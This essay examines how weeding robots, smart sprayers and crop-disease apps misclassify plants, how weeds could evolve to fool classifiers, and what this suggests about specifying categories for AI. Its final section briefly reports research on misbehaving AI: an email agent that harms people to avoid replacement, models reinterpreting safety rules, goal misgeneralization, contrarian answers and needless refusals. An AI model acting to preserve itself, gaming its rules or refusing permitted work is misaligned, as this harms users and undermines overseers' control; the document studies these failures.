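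The W4 lost even more of its crop. Gerhards and colleagues suspect, but didn't confirm, that its network mistook young beets for weeds, because such networks often struggle with plants that have only their seed leaves. The KULT-iSelect also relied on a camera but lost no beets. The results show that both seed maps and cameras can fail badly, but not that seed maps are better.

A larger test in Finland had the opposite problem. *Assessment of the Performance of a Field Weeding Location-Based Robot Using YOLOv8* (2024) describes the FD20's work in a 2-hectare beet field in 2023. In early July, the robot's part of the field had 4.3 weeds per square metre. That was about half the density on untreated ground but three times the 1.4 on sprayed ground. (A detector that found about 80% of the weeds in its test pictures did much of the counting, so these densities are approximate.)

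Most of the surviving weeds stood right beside the beets. The researchers had set the blades to skip a safety zone from 4 cm in front of each plant to 5 cm behind it. The beets were 18 cm apart, so the blades skipped half of each row. Weeds in the skipped stretches had little competition from other weeds, and the share of ground covered by weeds roughly tripled in eight days.

Setting the size of the safety zone therefore involves the same kind of tradeoff as setting a sprayer's decision threshold. A wide zone protects crop plants that come up in the wrong place, but it also protects the weeds next to them. Changing the zone costs nothing, but Gerhards and colleagues put the cost of using the FD20 robot at €733 per hectare, about twice that of broadcast herbicide, mainly because the robot moves at no more than 1 km per hour. Stefan Meldau, who manages KWS's project, concluded that none of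 the robots KWS had tested so far was completely ready.

### Marking the crop

A grower who transplants seedlings knows what each one is when it leaves the nursery tray. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, use this knowledge in a method they call crop signalling. They give every crop plant a mark that a machine can read, and the machine removes any plant without one. Kennedy, Fennimore and colleagues tested the method in eight tomato trials and six lettuce trials (*Crop signal markers facilitate crop detection and weed removal*, 2019). The mark was fluorescent paint on the plant itself in some trials, and in others a biodegradable drinking straw painted a fluorescent colour and set in the ground beside the plant.

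The weeding machine pulls a dark chamber along the row, and ultraviolet lamps inside it make the marks glow. Six mirrors give the camera side views, so it can usually find a mark even when a leaf hides it from one angle. Two blades cut through the soil about 2 cm down, open to pass around a marked plant and then close again. The software needs no training pictures of tomatoes or lettuce, and it identified close to 100% of the marked plants even among dense weeds.

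| | Marked crop, new machine | Standard cultivator |
|---|---|---|
| Weeds left in tomato, per m² | 11.2 | 113.2 |
| Weeds left in lettuce, per m² | 18.0 | 52.8 |
| Hand weeding afterwards in tomato, hours per hectare | 19.2 | 36.8 |
| Hand weeding afterwards in lettuce, hours per hectare | 39.6 | 72.0 |

The new machine left 90% fewer weeds than a standard cultivator in tomato and 66% fewer in lettuce, but this comparison overstates its advantage. The standard cultivator leaves a 15 cm band along the crop row untouched, so it hardly weeds the 15 to 18 cm strip where the researchers counted weeds. The trials show that marks let blades work close to the crop without measurably reducing yields. They don't show that marks work better than a camera trained to recognise the crop. The 48% and 45% savings in hand weeding matter more to growers, who have to pay for that work after using a standard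 cultivator.

More weeds survived in lettuce than in tomato, partly because the machine leaves about 2 cm around each plant uncut. A hectare had about 91,000 lettuces but only 17,000 tomato plants, so the machine left many more uncut patches in lettuce.

Crop signalling fails when a crop plant has no readable mark, because the machine then treats it as a weed. Marking every plant also takes a lot of work. In the lettuce trials, the researchers placed the straws by hand, and Kennedy and colleagues say their system isn't yet at commercial scale. Pieces of plastic label in harvested salad would be unacceptable.

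A fluorescent marker inside the plant would remove the need for labels. *Systemic crop signaling for automatic recognition* proposes treating the roots of lettuce and tomato seedlings with rhodamine B, a fluorescent dye that the plants absorb. Kennedy and colleagues would prefer a dye that growers could apply to seed, so that it would also work for crops sown directly in the field. Any such dye would have to be safe to eat.

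Plant breeders could also make the crop itself easier to recognise. *Genetic colouring could unlock robotic weeding* (King, 2024) describes a proposal by geneticists at the University of Copenhagen to alter the colour of crops so that cameras can distinguish them from their weedy relatives. Michael Palmgren, who led the proposal, has small changes in mind. Every seed would carry the trait, so nobody would have to label plants. There is no field evidence for the proposal yet.

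### Six leaves instead of one

An app can check more of each cassava plant for disease, whereas a seed map or a label on the crop would not show which plants are sick. Brown streak usually shows on the lower leaves and mite damage on the upper ones, so a farmer who checks only one leaf may pick the wrong one. In the field test of PlantVillage Nuru, Mrisho and colleagues also compared diagnoses from different numbers of leaves, using 15 plants for each condition.

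| Leaves checked | Mosaic disease | Brown streak disease | Green mite damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One upper leaf | 53% | 0% | 67% |
| One lower leaf | 73% | 33% | 47% |
| Three upper and three lower leaves | 93% | 73% | 93% |

With six leaves, Nuru correctly diagnosed 14, 11 and 14 of the 15 plants. (The paper's abstract instead gives a range of 74% to 88%.) The gain is large, but with so few plants, the true accuracy for brown streak (11 of 15) could be from about 48% to 89%. The developers built the six-leaf check into the app. Checking a fixed number of upper and lower leaves also helps because the app otherwise asks users to choose a leaf that looks unhealthy, which many farmers would find hard.

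Checking more leaves also creates more chances for a false alarm. Suppose one positive leaf is enough to call a plant diseased and the app's results on different leaves are independent. If $p$ is the chance that the app marks a given leaf, the chance that it marks at least one of six is $1 - (1 - p)^6$, the same formula as for six leaflets.

Nuru detected brown streak on 21% of leaves from affected plants and misdiagnosed 10% of leaves from healthy plants. The table applies the formula to both rates and adds a stricter rule that requires two positive leaves.

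| Rule | Plants with brown streak flagged | Healthy plants flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One leaf checked | 21% | 10% |
| At least one of six positive | 76% | 47% |
| At least two of six positive | 37% | 11% |

These figures are only illustrative. Leaves on the same plant share its variety, age and disease severity, so the app's errors tend to cluster. If the errors were independent, checking six leaves per plant should catch more than 99% of the plants with mosaic disease, but Nuru missed one of the 15.

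The trial provides little evidence about false alarms because it included only five healthy plants. Nuru was wrong about three of their 30 leaves. Under the one-leaf rule, those errors would have caused one to three false alarms, depending on how many plants the three leaves came from. Mrisho and colleagues give no six-leaf result for the healthy plants.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the farmer does with the results. Suppose 20 of 100 plants have brown streak, and the farmer wants to take cuttings only from plants that the app passes. At the rates in the table, checking one leaf per plant would leave about 88 plants, 18% of them diseased. Checking six leaves and rejecting any plant with a positive leaf would leave about 47 plants, 10% of them diseased. Checking six leaves is a good choice if the farmer needs cuttings from only 40 plants, but a bad one if the farmer uproots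 every flagged plant, because about 38 of the 53 uprooted plants would have been healthy.

Checking extra leaves doesn't help with latent infections. In their 2020 study, Mrisho and colleagues suggest that a portable virus test could confirm doubtful cases, but nobody had yet developed one for use in the field with these diseases.

### Handing doubtful cases to a person

An app can also send a picture to a person instead of giving an answer when the highest probability it assigns to any category is too low. This helps only if that probability tends to be lower when the app is wrong, and if the person is more likely than the app to be right.

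Confidence that is accurate on familiar pictures can become misleading in a new field. Ergün, Okumus and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence and uncertainty aware deep learning for reliable grape leaf disease diagnosis*, trained networks to separate healthy grape leaves from diseased ones and tested them on 500 pictures from four Turkish vineyards that had supplied no training pictures. They measured the expected calibration error, which sorts the predictions into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

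$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$, and $N$ is the total. On familiar pictures, one network was 99.6% accurate, with a calibration error of 0.0055, about half a percentage point. In the new vineyards, its accuracy fell to 72%, but its average confidence was still 81%, and its calibration error rose to 0.287.

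Ergün and colleagues then applied temperature scaling, which divides all the network's scores by one number before softmax turns them into probabilities. They report that this cut the calibration error to 0.038, but also that average confidence after scaling was 55% while accuracy stayed at 72%. The calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which is 0.17 here, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong.

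Even a correct version of this remedy wouldn't make wrong answers easier to pick out. With two labels, dividing the scores by the same number moves every confidence towards 50% but keeps them in the same order, so an app that asks for help with its least confident 30% of leaves would choose the same leaves before and after scaling. If the app used a fixed cut-off instead, scaling would change how many leaves it asked about. For example, with an average confidence of 55%, an app that asked for help below 80% would do so for most leaves.

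Ergün and colleagues don't report how accuracy would change if the network skipped its least confident answers. They also removed ambiguous leaves from the vineyard pictures, the ones an app would most need to hand over.

The benefit also depends on who labels the pictures the app hands over. Suppose an app labels 65 of 100 cassava pictures correctly, as Nuru's 2020 version did on average. It hands over the 30 with the least certain labels, 12 of which it would have labelled correctly. It labels 53 of the other 70 correctly. If people do as well on the doubtful pictures as they did in the test by Mrisho and colleagues, trained researchers (86% correct) would raise the total from 65 to about 79, and trained extension officers (49%) would raise it to 68. Trained farmers (23%) would lower it to 60.

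People may do better in a field than in a picture test, but they probably also find doubtful cases harder than average. Nuru can connect farmers with experts, but only where the phone has a network connection, and its developers designed the app to work offline.

A weeding machine can't wait for a person to check doubtful cases, so it needs a safe default. When the W4 robot can't identify the crop row, it hoes only between the rows, along lines recorded at sowing. This default wouldn't save a beet if the robot found the row but its network labelled the beet a weed with high confidence.

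## Will weeds evolve to look like crops?

If a weeding machine mistakes a beet for a weed, the farmer loses one beet, but if it mistakes a weed for a beet, the weed may set seed. If the machine missed the weed because of its appearance, the offspring may look the same. Over many seasons, this can lead to crop mimicry, in which weeds evolve to resemble the crop because weeding removes those that do not.

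McElroy (2014), in *Vavilovian Mimicry*, describes a process involving a crop, a weed that resembles it, and an operator that tells them apart, which can be a person, an animal or a machine. (Biologists call the crop the "model", a term unrelated to trained models.) The Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov described such cases in the early 20th century. He concluded that rye began as a weed in wheat and barley fields, came to resemble those crops, and became a crop itself where cold and poor soil limited the growth of wheat and barley.

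### Seeds that a machine couldn't separate

False flax, an oilseed plant also called camelina, grew as a weed among flax. Farmers cleaned their flax seed by winnowing, which uses moving air to separate light material from heavy. Small, light false flax seeds blew away with the chaff, but those that travelled as far as flax seeds landed in the same pile, and farmers sowed them with the next crop. Winnowing therefore favoured weeds with seeds like the crop's, even though it did not involve identifying plants by sight.

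People also grew false flax on purpose, so its crop traits, such as larger seeds, may have first arisen either in weeds of flax fields or under deliberate cultivation. In *Molecular and archaeological evidence on the geographical origin of domestication*, Brock, Ritchey and Olsen (2022) couldn't determine which.

A form of common vetch that grew among lentils is a clearer case. Common vetch usually has round seeds, but this form had flat ones that farmers couldn't separate from lentils. Some Soviet scientists claimed that lentils had turned into vetch. McElroy recounts how Rowlands refuted them in 1959. The flat-seeded plants couldn't breed with lentils, but they bred with ordinary vetch, and in the second generation about three plants had round seeds for every one with flat seeds. A single recessive gene produces that ratio, so a very small genetic change can be enough to make a weed hard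 to remove.

### Barnyardgrass in hand-weeded rice

Barnyardgrass usually sprawls and has red or purple stem bases. In Chinese rice paddies, many plants instead grow upright with green stem bases, like rice, and look most like it as seedlings. Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019) compared the genomes of 328 barnyardgrass plants from the Yangtze River basin. The rice-like plants split from the others about 1,000 years ago and were less genetically diverse, which suggests that they descend from a small group of survivors.

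Low diversity alone could just mean that a few plants happened to colonise the paddies. The stronger evidence is that the genome regions with signs of selection contain 87 genes thought to affect plant shape. One of them, LAZY1, controls how far the side shoots lean outwards.

The genomes show that something favoured a rice-like shape, but not that farmers caused this by weeding out the plants they could tell apart from rice. Growing in a dense stand of rice might also favour upright plants. Crowding is a weaker explanation for the green stem base, however. The date also fits a period when the region's population was growing quickly and needed more rice, so farmers may have weeded more intensively.

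According to *Hiding in plain sight*, from Washington University in St. Louis, ordinary barnyardgrass is a major weed in the United States, but the rice-like form never became widespread in the country's main rice region. Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the genome study, speculates that mechanised farming removed the advantage of looking like rice. If so, weeding by camera could bring that advantage back.

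### When a classifier does the weeding

Guy Coleman, a weed scientist at the University of Copenhagen, expects image-based weeding to select for mimics too. In *Weed Look-Alikes Could Pose Threat to Camera-Based Weed Detection*, an article from the weed research network GROW, Coleman points to barnyardgrass and asks, "If that selection led to mimicry, why shouldn't algorithms?" Coleman adds that machines will weed much larger areas than the people who probably caused the change in barnyardgrass, and will do so more often. Mimicry might also evolve faster if machines share a classifier, because they would tend to miss the same kinds of plants, while people weeding by hand tend to miss different ones.

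Weeds can evolve to look like crops to a classifier only if the traits it uses vary between weeds and pass from parent to offspring. For the 2024 doctoral thesis *Opportunities and constraints for image-based weed recognition in large-scale production systems*, Coleman tested this in a greenhouse with annual ryegrass, a weed of wheat, and a classifier trained to tell the two apart. Coleman reports that two generations of selection for wheat-like ryegrass changed the shape of the plants. The heritability was 0.43, meaning that inherited differences accounted for 43% of the variation.

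Breeders use heritability to predict how far a trait will move in one generation:

$$R = h^2 S$$

Here $h^2$ is the heritability, $S$ is the difference between the average parent and the average plant before selection, and $R$ is the resulting change in the offspring. Suppose resemblance to wheat follows a bell curve, and a machine kills every ryegrass plant except the 10% that look most like wheat. The survivors are 1.75 standard deviations more wheat-like than average, so their offspring are 0.43 × 1.75, or 0.75, standard deviations more wheat-like. The same machine would miss 30% of those offspring and, after killing the rest, 49% of the next generation.

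This is close to a worst case. Heritability is probably lower in the field than in a greenhouse, where growing conditions are more even. Some differences in appearance aren't inherited at all. False flax, for instance, readily changes its growth habit with its surroundings. Many of next year's weeds will also come from older seed in the soil. If half of them do, and the machine still misses 10% of those, its overall miss rate after one generation would be 20% instead of 30%.

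For weeds to evolve to look like crops, the machine must also keep missing the same kinds of plant. A weed that survives because a leaf hid it or a nozzle clogged has no advantage to pass on to its offspring. But Coleman's thesis found that detectors often confused plants that looked alike, and such errors are likely to recur. The risk is probably greatest for grass weeds in cereals, such as blackgrass in wheat, because they already resemble the crop.

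The survivors must then set seed, as some did after targeted spraying in Arkansas and Pennsylvania. If a farmer pulls them out first, they contribute nothing to the next generation.

### Looking like the crop isn't the only way to survive

The appearance that helps a weed escape spraying depends on how the developer defined the categories. *Focus on the weeds spray everything else*, from the Australian Herbicide Resistance Initiative, describes networks that identify canola and treat every other plant as a weed. A weed that looks unlike anything in the training pictures should still count as a weed, so the main way to survive is to resemble canola. A detector trained to find particular weed species can also miss a plant that resembles neither the crop nor those species, such as a known weed in a form absent from the training pictures.

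If a classifier relies on the wrong cue, weeds could evolve to match that cue without looking like the crop to a person. For example, if a weeding machine's network recognised wheat mainly by its shade of green, ryegrass of that shade would be more likely to survive, even if its leaves were the wrong shape. A farmer could easily spot these plants, whereas both the farmer and the machine might miss a true look-alike.

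Weeds might also evolve to be small when the sprayer passes. Most of the weeds that See & Spray missed were small, so repeated spraying could favour plants that emerge late or grow slowly at first. Nobody has shown that this is happening, but weeds have changed their timing under another control method. Some Australian farmers collect or destroy weed seeds during the grain harvest, which works only if the seeds are still on the plant. Country News' *Managing the irony of harvest weed seed control* reports that on one farm 86% of wild radish pods had fallen before harvest, compared with 0% to 3% on neighbouring farms and roadsides. The farm could be unusual for other reasons, but local weather is probably not one of them, because the other plants grew nearby.

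### How this differs from ordinary distribution shift

In the barley and cowpea studies, accuracy fell in a new season because the plants or the pictures had changed for reasons unrelated to the network. Here the network's own errors help to determine what grows next. Let $q(x)$ be the share of this season's weeds with appearance $x$, and $m(x)$ the chance that the machine misses a weed with that appearance. Among the weeds it leaves alive, the share with appearance $x$ is

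$$q^*(x) = \frac{q(x)\,m(x)}{\sum_{x'} q(x')\,m(x')}$$

If appearance is heritable, next season's weeds shift from $q$ towards $q^*$, in which the weeds that are hardest to detect are more common. A dry spring can make weeds easier or harder to recognise, whereas selection by the machine always favours plants that it misclassifies.

Testing the machine on last season's weeds would therefore tend to overstate how well it will do next season. Collecting pictures from more farms would help less than it does against ordinary distribution shift, because some of the plants the network needs to learn don't exist yet.

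### Would better machines prevent it?

Eugene Law, a weed ecologist at Ohio State University, tells GROW that machines don't get tired, bored or hot, so they should make fewer mistakes than people. Fewer mistakes leave fewer weeds to set seed. But a tired person misses weeds largely regardless of their appearance, and those survivors dilute the mimics. A machine that misses only the 1% of ryegrass that looks most like wheat selects more strongly than one that misses 10%. By the same calculation as before, the first machine would miss 12% of the survivors' offspring. Far fewer weeds would survive, though, so older seed and pollen from elsewhere would probably dilute the change much more.

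Law also suggests adding infrared or multispectral cameras, which record light that people can't see. A weed might then have to match the crop's reflectance as well as its shape. That should slow mimicry, because few plants would happen to have all the traits needed, but mimicry could still evolve. McElroy counts herbicide resistance as a kind of mimicry, since a resistant weed responds to the chemical as a tolerant crop does, and weeds have evolved resistance many times without changing their appearance.

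Retraining is a stronger defence because a developer can update a network several times in one season, while most of these weeds have one generation a year. Each update also changes which plants the network misses, so weeds would have less time to adapt to any one version. Farmers who use Carbon Robotics' laser weeder can correct its network themselves.

Seed cleaning offers some precedent. Darnel, a grass that looks much like wheat, was a serious weed until sorting machines could separate its seeds from the grain. Brock and colleagues think better seed cleaning is probably also one reason weedy false flax has nearly disappeared, along with herbicides and farmers giving up the plant as a crop.

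Retraining depends on someone noticing the missed weeds, and the closest mimics are the easiest to overlook. Pseudo-labelling would only reinforce the mistake. As weeds become more like the crop, more plants of both kinds look the same, and appearance no longer fully determines the category. This raises the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach from images. Retraining can't get below that rate, so a developer who reaches it can catch more weeds only by destroying more of the crop.

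Methods that don't depend on a plant's own appearance would still work if weeds evolved to look like crops. A weed that resembles a tomato plant won't have the fluorescent straw that marks the crop. It usually won't be on a robot's seed map either, unless its seeds were sown with the crop, as false flax seeds were, because the robot would then record their positions too.

Broadcast herbicides and ordinary tillage also kill mimics, but they don't remove the mimics' advantage. If a herbicide kills 90% of the weeds that the machine missed, regardless of appearance, the remaining 10% are just as crop-like as before, but there are fewer of them to produce seed. Suppose that without the herbicide, survivors and older seed would each supply half of next year's weeds. With it, survivors supply only about 9%, and the machine's miss rate rises from 10% to about 12% instead of 20%.

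Coleman recommends combining methods for this reason and warns against letting one algorithm control all of them. If the same classifier guides both a sprayer and a hoe, a weed it misclassifies as wheat escapes both.

### How farmers would find out

The ryegrass experiment is the only known case of selection for crop mimicry under machine vision. There seem to be no reports of such selection on farms, but this is weak reassurance because See & Spray came out only in 2022, so an annual weed has had at most five generations under it. The increase in weeds on the lowest setting in Arkansas isn't evidence of mimicry, since missed weeds multiply whether or not their appearance changes.

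A farm's miss rate could rise without evolution, because of the weather, the camera, a software update, or plants that look different only because of where they grew. To test for evolution, researchers would need to collect seed from weeds that survived the machine and from the same species in nearby fields that had never been machine-weeded. They could then grow both groups side by side, photograph them at the same age with the same camera, and run the same version of the classifier on all the pictures. If it missed more of the plants from the machine-weeded fields, the difference would probably be inherited. Seed stored before a farm first used the machine would make an even better comparison.

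The barnyardgrass team did something similar on a larger scale. Fan's *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* describes growing more than 800 collections of the weed in one experimental paddy, with three replicates of each, and repeating the work the next year with about 250. Fan also asks whether mimicry has a cost for the weed and whether barnyardgrass is losing its resemblance to rice now that farmers use herbicides. If mimicry is costly, a few years of weed control that ignores appearance might reverse the mimicry.

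Researchers would need more plants to detect the change earlier, when it is smaller. About 60 seedlings from each group would usually be enough to detect a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 30%, but detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take nearly 700. The seedlings should come from many parents, because siblings tend to look alike and a few unusual families could otherwise account for the whole difference.

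## What the trials show about specifying categories for AI that acts

Someone has to decide which plants a machine should kill before anyone can count the weeds it missed. Farmers and developers can specify this with labelled examples, an explicit rule, or by working out the consequences of treating a plant or leaving it. A knee-high pigweed between two soybean rows is a target under all three methods, but a small one beside the row may not be.

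### One pigweed seedling under three specifications

Suppose a pigweed seedling 2.5 cm tall comes up 2 cm from a soybean row, and a network gives it a 60% probability of being a weed.

If examples define the category, the answer depends on the pictures people labelled and on the decision threshold. In 2022, See & Spray would have treated this seedling at its highest setting (a threshold of 0.4) but left it untreated at its medium setting (0.7). With more seedlings in the training pictures, the network might have given the same plant a score of 95%.

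An explicit rule could define every plant outside the crop row as a weed. The camera-guided hoe in the German trials kept its blades 2.5 cm from the row, so it would leave any seedling closer than that, whatever its species. A different rule could name the species, such as "kill all pigweed in soybeans". A pigweed seedling that close to the row would then be a target, but a machine can follow this rule only if it recognises pigweed, which usually takes a network trained on examples.

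To specify the category by consequences, a grower compares the average cost of treating a plant with that of leaving it. At the earlier prices, a treatment costs 1 cent and a missed weed costs 10 cents. The seedling has a 60% chance of being a weed, so leaving it costs 0.6 × 10, or 6 cents on average, and the sprayer should spray. A laser would also destroy the seedling if it were a soybean, and there is a 40% chance of that 90-cent loss. Firing therefore costs 1 + 0.4 × 90, or 37 cents on average, so the laser should leave the seedling alone. A tenant who will give up the field after harvest might count only 1.5 cents for a missed weed. Leaving the seedling then costs 0.9 cents on average, which is less than the 1 cent for spraying, so even the sprayer should leave it.

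| Specification | Treat the seedling? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, threshold 0.4 | Yes | Other training pictures |
| Examples, threshold 0.7 | No | Other training pictures |
| Rule: weeds are plants outside the row | No | A position 1 cm further from the row |
| Consequences, sprayer, owner | Yes | A much cheaper miss |
| Consequences, sprayer, tenant | No | A longer lease |
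| Consequences, laser, owner | No | A probability above 91% |

A rule is easy to check, but its author has to foresee the cases. The seed-mapping robot's rule did not account for rapeseed that came up outside its safety zone. Defining categories by their consequences comes closest to what the grower cares about, but it depends on costs that nobody knows well and on a probability that still comes from examples. Commercial machines combine these methods. See & Spray learns from examples and uses a sensitivity setting as a rough substitute for the grower's costs.

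### Many concepts fit the same examples

In *Magical Categories* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised Bill Hibbard's proposal to train simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then build the result into more intelligent machines as their values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces, because the training examples would not settle whether those count as smiles.

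Part of the argument is a count. A picture of 256 by 256 black or white pixels can take $N = 2^{65536}$ forms, so there are $2^N$ ways to sort all possible pictures into "smile" and "not smile". Each labelled picture rules out half of them, and after $n$ different pictures

$$2^{N-n}$$

remain. Exactly half of those put any given new picture among the smiles, and half don't. The labels alone therefore give no information about a picture that isn't in the training set. What the network does with it depends on inductive bias, its built-in tendency to arrive at some boundaries rather than others that fit equally well.

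Critics reply that this count weights every possible concept equally, which training doesn't do. They are right that the count alone predicts very little. If networks picked at random among the boundaries that fit, the PlantVillage network could not have labelled 99% of held-out leaves correctly. Yudkowsky also mocked the idea of teaching a network chess by training it on winning and losing games, but networks trained on game records have since learned to play. The count does show that what a network learns depends on its bias toward some of the fitting boundaries over others, and only tests can show whether that bias suits the conditions in which people will use the network.

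Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than people do, so a molecular smiley face would not fool it. Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is trivial, and the difficulty is that which of them belongs in the category depends on what people want. Volunteer maize supports Yudkowsky's point, because recognising maize perfectly doesn't settle whether to spray it.

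Hibbard's reply has held up better in another respect, since large language models can now sensibly answer whether people would want molecular smiley faces. The remaining disagreement is about whether a system that can answer the question will also act on the answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game-playing agent whose training rewarded it if and only if it collected a coin. The agent learned to go to the end of the level, because doing so had nearly always coincided with getting the coin in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives other cases in which the designers specified the task correctly but the system competently pursued something else.

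Yudkowsky adds that even a perfect concept of a smile would make a bad goal, since a powerful enough machine could get smiles by force. He concludes that neither labelled examples nor written definitions are enough, but he doesn't offer a method that is. He also points out that new technology creates cases people haven't made up their minds about, so earlier labels couldn't contain the answer.

### The tank story and some better evidence

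Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with a story about the US Army that he says may not be true. Researchers supposedly trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it labelled another 100 photographs perfectly. In the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance, because all the tank pictures came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days.

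The tank story is probably not true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay by the writer Gwern, collects decades of versions that disagree about the country, the date, the number of photographs and what the network had learned. None can be traced to a first-hand report. The story likely began at a talk in the early 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested from the audience that a network might be detecting brightness. The research that best fits the story used a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the pictures.

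The essay also argues that the story exaggerates a real problem. Developers now usually start from networks trained on large, varied collections and add brightened and darkened copies of their pictures, so a network could rarely succeed by measuring brightness. If biased collections often ruined working systems, people could cite real cases instead of a legend. Plant disease research has documented failures, but their causes are less clear. For example, a network could have recognized PlantVillage's rusted maize leaves by the black paper behind them, but nobody has shown that such cues caused most of the loss in accuracy on pictures from elsewhere.

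*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) focuses more on systems that fail without warning. Its example is a cleaning robot that uses harsh factory chemicals in an office, or tries to wash a pet because it has never encountered one. According to the paper, a system should often still perform well when conditions change, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. The grape network met neither requirement in the Turkish vineyards, where it was less accurate and overconfident.

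Many remedies for changed conditions assume that the inputs change while the right label for each input stays the same. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls this assumption very strong and untestable, since developers have few or no labels from the new setting. The assumption can be false on a farm, where last year's crop can become this year's weed, but a farmer can test it by labelling some plants.

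D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) provide the best experimental evidence that training does not fully determine which concept a model learns, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They trained the same CNN 50 times on a large set of everyday photographs, changing only the random numbers used in training. The 50 networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores on the pixelated copies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 would typically differ by about 11 points, and no one could have told from the ordinary test which was better.

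They found the same thing in medicine. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more from one another on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the unfamiliar one. Ten networks for skin conditions varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain most of that variation. Only one skin type showed fairly good evidence of a real difference.

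D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures in which a misleading cue is the best predictor in the training data. For instance, some skin cancer pictures show ink marks that doctors drew around suspicious spots. Networks that learn to use the ink should all fail in the same way without it, whereas underspecified networks fail in different ways from one another. The potato network whose scores varied so much between runs looks underspecified, though each run also used a different portion of the pictures.

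Underspecification explains less of the loss than the paper's emphasis might suggest. The average network lost 56 points on the pixelated pictures, far more than the differences between networks, so most of the loss was common to all 50. That common part could still come from a bias that all networks of this design share. As D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge, retraining with new random numbers covers only a small part of what other designs or pictures might produce.

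### Variety and stated reasons

If many concepts fit the examples, a developer can add examples that separate them or supply something other than examples. Recent work on language models gives some support to both approaches.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models on patterns in which each word could be tied to a particular role, then tested them with the roles reversed. A model should pass this test only if it had learned the rule rather than memorised which words go where. When each word had always appeared in the same role during training, models with a vocabulary of only 100 words failed, but those with larger vocabularies passed. So a shortcut can be available throughout training without the model coming to depend on it, perhaps because memorising many words is harder than learning one rule. This agrees with the missing-examples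 view that variety matters, but the task used artificial word patterns, so the result may not apply to images of leaves.

Stating the rule in words may also help. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) starts with small training sets that several arithmetic rules fit equally well, and uses a written description of the task as an extra training signal to favour the intended rule.

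In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show most clearly how stating reasons affects what a model learns. They trained two copies of a language model on documents about its intended values. One copy's documents explained a preference for certain cheeses by their low price, and the other's by their link to America. Both copies then learned from identical examples, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first tended to choose cheaper items in areas like art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Since the examples were the same, the stated reasons must have determined which concept each copy learned from them.

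In a more serious test, a model working as a company's email agent learned that it might be replaced and could do harm to prevent this. Documents explaining the intended behaviour, followed by examples, cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. With only examples that included written reasoning, the rates were 48% and 14%. Neither the documents alone nor the examples alone worked nearly as well as both together.

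Li and colleagues also compared a short list of rules with two longer versions, one that explained the reasons for each rule and one that added detailed subrules. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour. One model reinterpreted its safety rules to justify harm in 20% of cases with the short list, 12% with the added subrules and 2% with the added reasons. Anthropic has similarly concluded from training its Claude models that examples of good behaviour are often insufficient and that teaching the principles behind them can work better.

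OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) gives reason for caution. It compared a model trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well with one trained on documents about systems that behave badly. The models differed on questions similar to the documents, but not consistently in conversations, and they showed no measurable difference on average when they worked as agents. These results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues, because OpenAI used fictional scenarios rather than explanations of a specification, and its later training contained no examples of good behaviour for the documents to explain.

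Most plant classifiers take a picture and return a label, so they can't use a reason for acting. A model that also reads text could in principle use the fact that a pigweed missed today will be too big to kill in two weeks. This is worth trying because CLIP got good results on potato leaves using written descriptions of each disease. But those descriptions covered symptoms rather than reasons for acting, and nobody seems to have tested reasons on a sprayer.

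### How far the farm results carry over

The farm trials are useful evidence about AI more widely because their failures can be explained without a hostile machine or a careless developer. Plant pathologists and weed scientists labelled the pictures in good faith and mostly competently, and the networks passed the usual tests and failed only in use.

Much larger models can fail in a similar way. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out that a chatbot's training data shows that a behaviour should sometimes occur, but rarely shows the full boundary of when. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the right answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Something in the wording had apparently triggered a habit of contradicting the user. Murray and colleagues built a program to search for such failures. When it searched for needless refusals,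 all 75 of its final results for GPT-5.1 were genuine failures, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures don't measure how often the failures occur in ordinary use, because the program deliberately looks for them. Newer models have since replaced both. The researchers also traced many failures in an open model to accidental patterns in its public training data.

The strongest reason to doubt the comparison is that most farm networks were small and narrowly trained. Broader training often helped a great deal, as it did for DINOv3 on Swiss dock, but it may not remove the problem entirely. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a network first trained on 300 million pictures, and the spread between retrained copies was still about nine times as large on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones.

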